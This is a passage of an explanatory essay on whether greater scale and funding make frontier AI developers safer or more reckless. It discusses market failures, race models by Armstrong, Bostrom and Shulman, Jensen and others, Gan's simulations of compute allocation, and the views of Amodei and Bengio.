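# Does greater scale and funding make AI developers safer or more reckless?

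## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. There are only a few. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, estimates that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Investors have so far been willing to pay. Anthropic raised $81.3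 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

People disagree about how greater scale and funding affect AI developers' safety. A rich company can afford tests, specialists and delays that a poor one cannot, but it can also afford to build a dangerous system sooner. The answer depends first on how we define "safer" and "larger", and then on which effect is stronger.

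### What "safer" and "scale" mean

Calling a developer safer may mean that it spends more on safety research, which is work meant to reduce the harm that models may cause by accident or through misuse. It may also mean that the developer's safety share, the fraction of its total research effort that goes to safety, has risen, or that its actions reduce the risk to the world.

A firm's safety spending can rise while safety's share of its research budget falls. For example, a hypothetical firm has a research budget of $1 billion and spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on capability research, the work of making models able to do more. Some years later its budget is $10 billion, with $600 million for safety and $9.4 billion for capability research. Safety spending has risen sixfold, but capability spending has risen a little more than tenfold, so safety's share has fallen from 10%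 to 6%. The firm can truthfully announce record safety spending even though safety has lost ground relative to capability research.

Neither figure is enough to determine whether the world is at less risk, because that depends on how well safety work offsets capability work. Two hypothetical rules give opposite results. If risk rises in proportion to capability spending and falls in proportion to safety spending, the firm's growth has raised the risk by about 74%. If doubling the safety budget cuts risk to a quarter instead of a half, the same growth has lowered it by about 71%. Nobody has measured the actual relationship, which may differ from one danger to another.

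Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a fuller version in which a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51% in Gan's baseline case. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. These figures come from a calibrated simulation and depend on its assumptions, but they illustrate how a laboratory could devote much more compute to safety, achieve a real reduction in risk and remain extremely dangerous.

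"Scale" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a developer's size, measured in revenue, compute, staff or users; its funding, the money it has available to spend; or its lead, the gap in capability or time between the front-runner and the next developer. An investment boom that enriches every developer equally makes them all bigger without changing the front-runner's lead. A large cash balance can also make a firm look freer than it is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, but had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute purchases, about six times its cash.

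### Why firms may take too little care, and what size changes

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than the firm and its customers, so the firm does not count it as a cost. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that enables someone to create intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the product's price.

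Competition adds a separate problem. In a made-up example, two developers finish comparable models at the same time, and each can either spend three more months testing or release at once. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If only one tests, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $13 billion. If both release, each earns $8 billion. Each developer therefore earns more by releasing, whether its rival tests ($13 billion rather than $10 billion) or releases ($8 billion rather than $5 billion). So both release, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, makes the same argument from inside the industry, saying that every frontier company invests too little in safety because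 falling behind would be too damaging.

Now suppose that each untested release also does $4 billion of expected harm to outsiders. The two firms ignore this harm, and so would a single firm without rivals, so ending the competition would not by itself make firms account for it. If courts made each firm pay the full $4 billion, a hasty release would earn $9 billion against a careful rival and $4 billion against a hasty one. Testing would then earn more in both cases, and both firms would test. If victims could recover only $1 billion, the firms would still release without testing.

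An AI developer may invest too little in safety even when the harm falls on businesses that pay for its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money and reputation. The supplier gains from a safer model only through the fees it can negotiate, so it receives only part of the benefit and may invest too little. But competition among the agencies generally pushes their own safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, but it gives a reason not to assume that competition always reduces care.

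Bengio and colleagues group these problems as market failures. They write that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first, and a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments face a similar trade-off when they see AI as strategically important and doubt that other countries will hold back. Liability law might correct some of this, but responsibility for a harm is spread across the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it and the users, and it is unclear how well existing law can deal with this. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence so far on whether these work in the long run. Most of these claims are about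 what firms *may* do, and they apply to firms of any size.

Size could weaken these incentives in several ways. A safety technique costs about the same to discover whether a thousand customers use the product or a billion, so a large firm pays less for it per customer. A large firm also has more to lose, in reputation and in assets that a court could seize, whereas a small one may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the full harm it causes and so has too little incentive to prevent it. Large firms may also have more slack, which is the money or time left over once a firm has secured its survival and position, and this lets them postpone a release without fear of collapse. Finally, regulators can watch a few large firms more easily than hundreds of small ones.

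Other effects of size work against safety. The potential reward grows with size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. More compute and staff also speed up capability research, and this effect may strengthen as AI systems take over parts of the research. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

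Outside money also brings obligations. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep offering better models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion over five years.

Rich firms and their backers can also try to shape the rules, though money doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) follows an American political fund that began with over $100 million from technology investors and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and aimed to discourage regulation of AI. By October 2026 the fund was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force.

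### Two opposing views

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that a developer can grow rich and stay careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reasons that refusing to build powerful AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer was to build carefully, succeed commercially and so get companies to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". This approach depends on commercial success because rivals have little reason to copy a company without customers. There is also a scientific argument for size. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) restates its long-held position that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems, which few organisations can afford to build. Amodei concedes that commercial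 incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and now thinks that investment in safety is insufficient unless capability research also slows down.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, takes the opposite view. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies, Bengio (2026) argues that their chief executives are constrained by shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in. He writes that the companies have given safety research a lower priority, and that what remains of it does not slow the race enough. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the letter and the report's account of market failure are not independent opinions. He has a stake in the argument as well, because the letter invites researchers to join non-profit work such as LawZero, a laboratory he founded, to which the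 governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

Bengio is seeking billions more for LawZero, so he evidently does not think that funding in itself makes a laboratory reckless. He objects to shareholders and to racing. Amodei agrees that the present pace is dangerous, but the two disagree about whether a commercial developer will give up something valuable for safety when its rivals do not. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit independent evaluators by its own choice, but will slow its capability research only if the rest of the industry does too. The firms in the two-developer example behave this way, which supports Bengio's description of the constraint. But a company that sincerely wants a common rule and thinks that slowing down alone would achieve nothing would be equally likely to behave this way.

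Some people reject the terms of the debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that AI cannot be scaled up safely. If he is right, a developer's wealth matters mainly because it makes the danger arrive sooner. Mills also cites people who expect the threat of civil or criminal liability, or human ingenuity, to keep large systems safe.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

There are only about five developers at the frontier, so any pattern among them may be due to chance. If the two richest were also the two most careful, that would be weak evidence of a general rule, and a change of management at one developer could reverse the pattern.

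The share of compute that a developer spends on safety is also hard to measure, because it depends on what one counts. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish audited breakdowns of their compute. Their hypothetical example allots 64% to capability research, 4% to other research including safety, 4% to the classifiers that screen a model's traffic for misuse, and 19% to serving customers, with most of the rest idle. The safety share in this example is 4% of all compute, about 6% of research compute, or about 11% of research compute if the classifiers count as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that the boundary between capability research and other work is too fuzzy for any perfect classification. They would count doubtful cases as capability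 research, since a company under a limit has an incentive to relabel its work. Outsiders can rarely check how a company uses its compute. Anthropic tried to give the public some of this missing information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which put safety work at about 6% of the company's research compute for one week in July.

Spending measures effort, as do the grades that outside bodies give companies for their safety practices. Results are harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, and that evidence on whether developers' risk management works remains limited, partly because few incidents are publicly recorded. Even complete counts of incidents would mislead, because a developer with ten times the users would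 have about ten times the incidents at the same rate per use. Counts also cannot measure the risk of the catastrophes that worry people most, because none has happened.

If the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, differences between founders make companies hard to compare. Founders who fear a catastrophe may attract money and staff from people who share the fear, and may also spend more on safety. Funding and care would then rise together although neither caused the other. Anthropic is the obvious example. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and that now, as a $1 trillion public company, is losing allies who helped to make it. Following one company over time avoids some of this difficulty, since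 the founders often stay the same, but its models, its rivals and the law all change while it grows.

No single source of evidence overcomes all of these obstacles. A researcher using a mathematical model can vary funding while holding everything else fixed, but has to assume how safety and speed trade off. Studies of airlines, drug makers and oil producers can draw on many more firms and decades of recorded accidents and defects, but these industries differ from AI development. The histories of the AI developers themselves are the most directly relevant evidence, but they are also where cause and effect are hardest to separate. Using any of these sources requires establishing what varied (size, money in hand, a lead over rivals or the assets a firm stood to lose), what happened to safety and in which sense of the word, and how the first affected the second.

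## A model of developers racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it. The model focuses on the reward for finishing first. It doesn't include budgets, but the teams differ in capability, so it can be used to study what happens when one team pulls ahead or all of them improve together. In the 2016 journal version, the researchers caution that their practical conclusions depend on the results holding in more realistic models. Several such models now exist, and some of the results do not hold in them.

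### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The researchers call e enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike, and for a company it could represent the market it would lose by coming second.

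### How safe the leader chooses to be

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level more than D below it. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

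The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because it would lose everything in a disaster. It raises its safety level s until the follower is about to overtake it, which gives s = min(1, D/e), where D is its lead. Once D is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula from a more general model that includes luck, by letting the effect of luck shrink to zero. They also give the follower's choice, which is 1 − e times the leader's level. When the lead is smaller than e, these choices make the two scores equal, so one has to assume that the leader wins ties.

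Suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.8 and e = 0.8. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses s = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose s = 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The follower would get almost 0.3 by winning and 0.1 by losing, so it would overtake. At s = 0.25, the follower gets slightly less than 0.05 by winning and 0.05 by losing, so it stays behind.

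### What extra funding does

The model has no budgets, so treating funding as capability is an interpretation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives it some support, describing capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI without safety precautions, given its "talent, money, and other resources". On this reading, the effect of new money depends on who receives it. The table starts from the example above and keeps e at 0.8.

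| Change in capability | Leader | Follower | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Leader gains 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Follower gains 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Both gain 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both double | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the model, extra money makes the race safer if it goes to the leader. If it goes to the follower, the danger rises until the two are level, then falls as the follower pulls ahead. A follower that gained 0.8 would lead 1.6 to 1.0 and choose a safety level of 0.75, the same level the old leader would choose with that advantage.

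In the model, wealth affects safety only through the gap between the teams, so a general investment boom has no single effect, as the last two rows show. If doubling a developer's budget doubles its capability, a boom that doubles every budget widens the lead and lowers the risk. But if returns diminish so that doubling any budget adds the same fixed amount of capability, the boom leaves the lead and the risk unchanged. The model does not determine which case is closer to the truth.

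A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the model assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the team hoped to gain. This assumption is optimistic, since a firm without rivals could still ignore harm to outsiders, as in the earlier two-developer example.

### More rivals, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, m, with every value equally likely. When m is large, differences in capability tend to be large compared with what teams could gain by skimping on precautions. With two teams and e = 1, a lead of D has probability density 2(m − D)/m². The disaster risk at that lead is 1 − D, or zero if D is above 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − m/3 for m up to 1, so it is 67% at m = 1. At m = 4, the average risk is the integral of (1 − D) × 2(4 − D)/16 from 0 to 1, which is 11/48,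 or 23%.

Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public. With five teams instead of two, the same calculation gives 83% at m = 1 and 45% at m = 4, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be. In this model, investors' money therefore raises the risk if it brings new developers to the frontier, even if they are all as careful as the rest.

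With two teams and m = 1, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. Because e measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, a team that comes to see disaster as much worse than it had thought has, in effect, a lower e and will take more care. Bova and colleagues study another way to lower e, a "windfall clause" under which developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less because the winner keeps less. If the two teams in the worked example pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

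Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities tends to increase the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and m = 4, there is no risk if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When all capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks whenever the race is close. Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. At e = 0.5 and m = 1, for example, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still the safest.

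### How much depends on the assumptions

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a contest in which a higher score only improves a team's odds. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves those odds, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters more, skimping on precautions improves a team's odds less, so both teams take more care. Luck also changes the result about information. Except in highly decisive races, risk is lower when rivals can see each other's capabilities than when each sees only its own, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less.

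The assumption of a single winner also fits the present market poorly, since several frontier developers sell models at the same time. A lower e could represent this, because second place is worth having. But a developer that expects a later breakthrough to bring lasting dominance would still behave as if e were high.

Another assumption is that safety only slows a team down. Customers may pay more for a reliable product, and a rich developer may be able to buy both precautions and speed, as it can in models where developers have budgets. But some precautions take time that money cannot easily replace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, shortens the period in which researchers can study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive. If so, a well-funded developer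 could hire many more safety researchers and still leave them too little time.

The model also makes the risk depend only on the winner's choice, although a losing team's experiments could cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions affect the risk and find that the race becomes more dangerous, because each side bears the whole burden of its own precautions but both sides benefit. In the version where neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, and losing is as bad as disaster, giving both sides' precautions equal weight halves the level of safety that each chooses, unless that level was already at its maximum.

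*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that race for a prize while each one's work adds to a shared danger. The simulation covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap, even if each laboratory still ignores the danger it imposes on the others. The figure falls to 69% if the starting danger is 25%, and it is also lower if the laboratories' disregard for the danger to others is removed first. Gan assumes a racing speed and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories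 choose it, so the result describes what would explain such a race, not how strongly the prize motivates real companies.

### Developers who copy what works

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best reply to the others. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people imitate whoever is doing best. In this model, developers need a certain number of rounds of work to reach a prize, and they earn a smaller income in each round. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, v, but face a probability p of a disaster that destroys their earnings. Conditionally safe developers begin safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

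When the prize is large and near, the results depend on two thresholds for the risk p. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p, so they do worse than the safe pair if v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. Imitation favours safety only at a higher risk, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of opponents, safe behaviour does better if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

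For v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would earn more if all were safe. In a simulation with p = 75%, unsafe developers made up 81% of the population in the long run, but at p = 90% they almost disappeared. Conditional safety did not help at 75%, because a developer that starts safely has already fallen behind by the time it reacts. More competitors make the problem worse here too, as the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94% with five developers in each race.

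When the prize is distant, the result changes because income from current products matters more than the final reward, and a conditionally safe developer loses little if a rival cheats for one round. Han and colleagues find that conditional safety can limit unsafe behaviour even when outsiders rarely detect it.

All the developers in this model have the same resources, so it cannot directly show how funding affects caution. It does suggest that a company with large, steady revenue has more reason to be careful if that revenue is most of what it hopes to earn than if it is racing for a market many times larger.

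Han and colleagues also conclude that below the lower threshold, unsafe development is better for society and regulators should avoid preventing it. This holds only if nobody else gets hurt. *To regulate or not* (2019), a closely related paper, states that the risk falls only on the unsafe developer. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a disaster ruins everyone. Counting harm to others would lower the level of risk at which safety becomes the better choice for society.

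### Whether a leader will spend its lead on safety

The Armstrong model gives a reason to want a careful developer far in front, since a leader has time to spare and can use it for safety. In the worked example, the leader gives up 0.25 for safety although it is only 0.2 ahead. It can do so because the follower would rather lose to a somewhat safe rival than win and almost certainly cause a disaster. But this leader gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company usually earns more from a better AI model, so it may prefer to extend its lead.

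*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Safety knowledge advances at speed g, on a scale where a firm's maximum development speed is 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

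The outcome depends on the disaster rate that racing firms would face. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level cannot sustain restraint, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is unstable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would do better to hold back for a while. Between these rates, both restraint and racing are stable. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

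Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9 in which the leader is exactly level with safety knowledge and its rival is a little behind. If the rival will also show restraint once it catches up, the leader slows down and both stay safe. If the rival will race regardless, the leader races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396. Mowshowitz reads a similar position in Anthropic's prospectus, that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry does. When safety knowledge is far behind, the leader does not pause, because it would lose too much growth while the danger from its existing systems continued.

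In this model, firms that give more weight to future profits are more willing to hold back. A developer with secure funding might be more patient than one whose investors want quick returns, although Fudenberg and Koh do not model funding. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can develop in private for a long time can build a large lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms hold back only if this private period is short. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information about rivals is dangerous, probably because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does next.

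Even if the leader slows down, the world may still be in danger. In Gan's simulation, when one laboratory adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down too, but by less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The size of the lead also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which states' knowledge grows over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap between the states lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

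A leader also has to know that it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. The government put development before safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. It went ahead with the first test in July 1945 although some physicists still worried about a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. But Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to go ahead with the test. By then the United States had a lead over Germany and chose not to use it for further checks.

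There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied.

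The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. If both players had chosen safely in the previous round, those who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, estimated risk-taking rose slightly as their lead grew.

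## Models in which developers buy both safety and speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team starts with a fixed capability and chooses only how much of it to give up for safety. A real developer with more money can buy more capability and more safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. They examine how the risk of disaster changes when compute becomes cheaper for all developers or for only one.

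### How the model works

A developer's performance, p, depends on the compute it devotes to performance, X_p. Its safety, s, depends on the compute it devotes to safety, X_s, and on how powerful its system is:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are the developer's productivity in each kind of work. The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. If β is 0.5, for example, four times the compute doubles performance. The exponent θ represents how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more powerful. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer also spends more on safety. θ could be low or even negative in a market where only safe products sell, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

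The number s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in an alternative version only the winner can.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one developer's performance is three times its only rival's, it wins with probability 75%. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every developer d. The expected payoff is therefore

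(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − cost of compute.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve this model with algebra, so they used a computer program. It starts from a guess about what each developer spends, replaces each guess with the best reply to the others, and repeats this until nothing changes. The main results are patterns in simulations rather than theorems, but the researchers checked them across many combinations of parameters.

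In the model, funding matters only through the price of compute. Developers can always buy as much compute as they find worthwhile, so a gift of cash would not change their behaviour, but a discount on compute would, because it makes the next unit of safety or performance cheaper. The results therefore apply better to a developer whose backer supplies cheap compute than to one that has simply raised more money.

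### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to X_s^α divided by X_p^(θβ), so a developer that multiplies both kinds of spending by c multiplies its odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). If α is greater than θβ, growth makes the developer safer, and cheaper compute helps. If α is smaller, the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it.

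Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster quadruples both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 85%. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 74%. In both cases safety spending quadruples and safety's share of compute stays the same. Developers in the full model also adjust that share when the price changes, but Jensen and colleagues found that the condition still holds.

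### Funding one developer more than its rivals

A small discount for a single developer can reduce safety for the same reason a general price cut can, but a very large one pushes the chance of disaster towards zero. Once its rivals can hardly compete, the favoured developer no longer needs to put its compute into performance and can use it for safety. This result assumes a fixed prize. It may not hold if a developer gains from better performance even without competition, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

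A sponsor offering a smaller discount must choose which developer to help. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and a sponsor that can halve the price for either. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better when θ is low, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, helping the stronger one is better, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it, while the weaker one would cut corners even with the discount. But at the highest values of θ in their example, giving no discount is safer than helping either developer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better unless θ is −1 or lower, which would mean that doubling performance at least doubles the odds of safety.

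In the model, a sponsor often should not fund the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Funding that developer is better if its rival believes safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two developers' beliefs are closer together, funding the careful one can leave the world less safe than funding its rival.

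They also try a second definition, in which the careful developer expects to suffer more from a disaster. In one example where it expects to suffer twice as much, giving the *less* careful developer a discount led to the safer outcome at every value of θ they tested. The less careful developer responds to competition by cutting safety. If the careful developer gets the discount, its rival cuts more, and the careful developer may not be able to offset this with its own safety spending. If the less careful developer gets the discount, it faces less pressure, and the careful one sacrifices little safety to keep up. With different productivity figures, however, giving the careful developer the discount was better when θ was high.

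This weakens the case for backing a company just because it is somewhat more cautious than its rivals. The case is stronger if the backing is large enough to put the company far ahead or if its rivals are reckless. Jensen and colleagues also note that their reasoning does not apply to a developer that cares only about safety, because every developer in their model wants to win.

The model leaves out limits on a developer's resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources can reduce the danger. Above that number, extra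 resources increase the danger. Firms then expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if they stayed out of the race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can pursue both safety and capability.

### When competition uses up safety gains

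Money that goes only to safety research can still lead to more risk-taking. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rival states that may deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are avoiding the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer can lead the rivals to start using them. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some of the research's benefit or even outweigh it.

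Suppose a developer can release a modest system worth $100 billion with a 5% chance of disaster, or a powerful one worth $120 billion with a 30% chance. A disaster would leave it with nothing. The modest system is worth $95 billion on average and the powerful one $84 billion, so the developer releases the modest one. Safety researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 15%. It is now worth $102 billion on average, so the developer switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. In this example, any safety improvement that leaves the powerful system's risk between 5% and about 21% raises the chance of disaster. If competition had already forced the developer to release the powerful system, the same research would have cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 15%.

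In the same model, a gap between the states can raise the risk when enmity is high, because a laggard that is not far behind gambles on technology it does not yet understand. Helping it catch up therefore reduces the shared risk, whereas in the Armstrong model doing so would increase the risk. A laggard that is weak, or less hostile to the leader, avoids risky technology until it has caught up.

Gan estimates a related effect in the simulation of three racing laboratories described earlier. If the laboratories learned 25% more from each month of safety research and kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

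In Gan's simulation, a rule that raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute cuts the chance of catastrophe to 54%. The laboratories respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research and leaving none for customers. The simulation probably exaggerates this response, because real companies need revenue from customers, and revenue does not affect the simulated laboratories' decisions.

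### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

In a separate model, Gan considers a single laboratory under a regulator and asks where additional safety compute should come from. The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At this pace, it gets through the period covered by the racing simulation in the same 18 months.

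The danger at any moment is

(danger from the current model + danger from training a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first danger builds up with each month a model is in use, and the second with each gain in capability. At the starting safety share, a year of research adds enough knowledge to cut all later danger by about 64%. More compute speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns: doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster.

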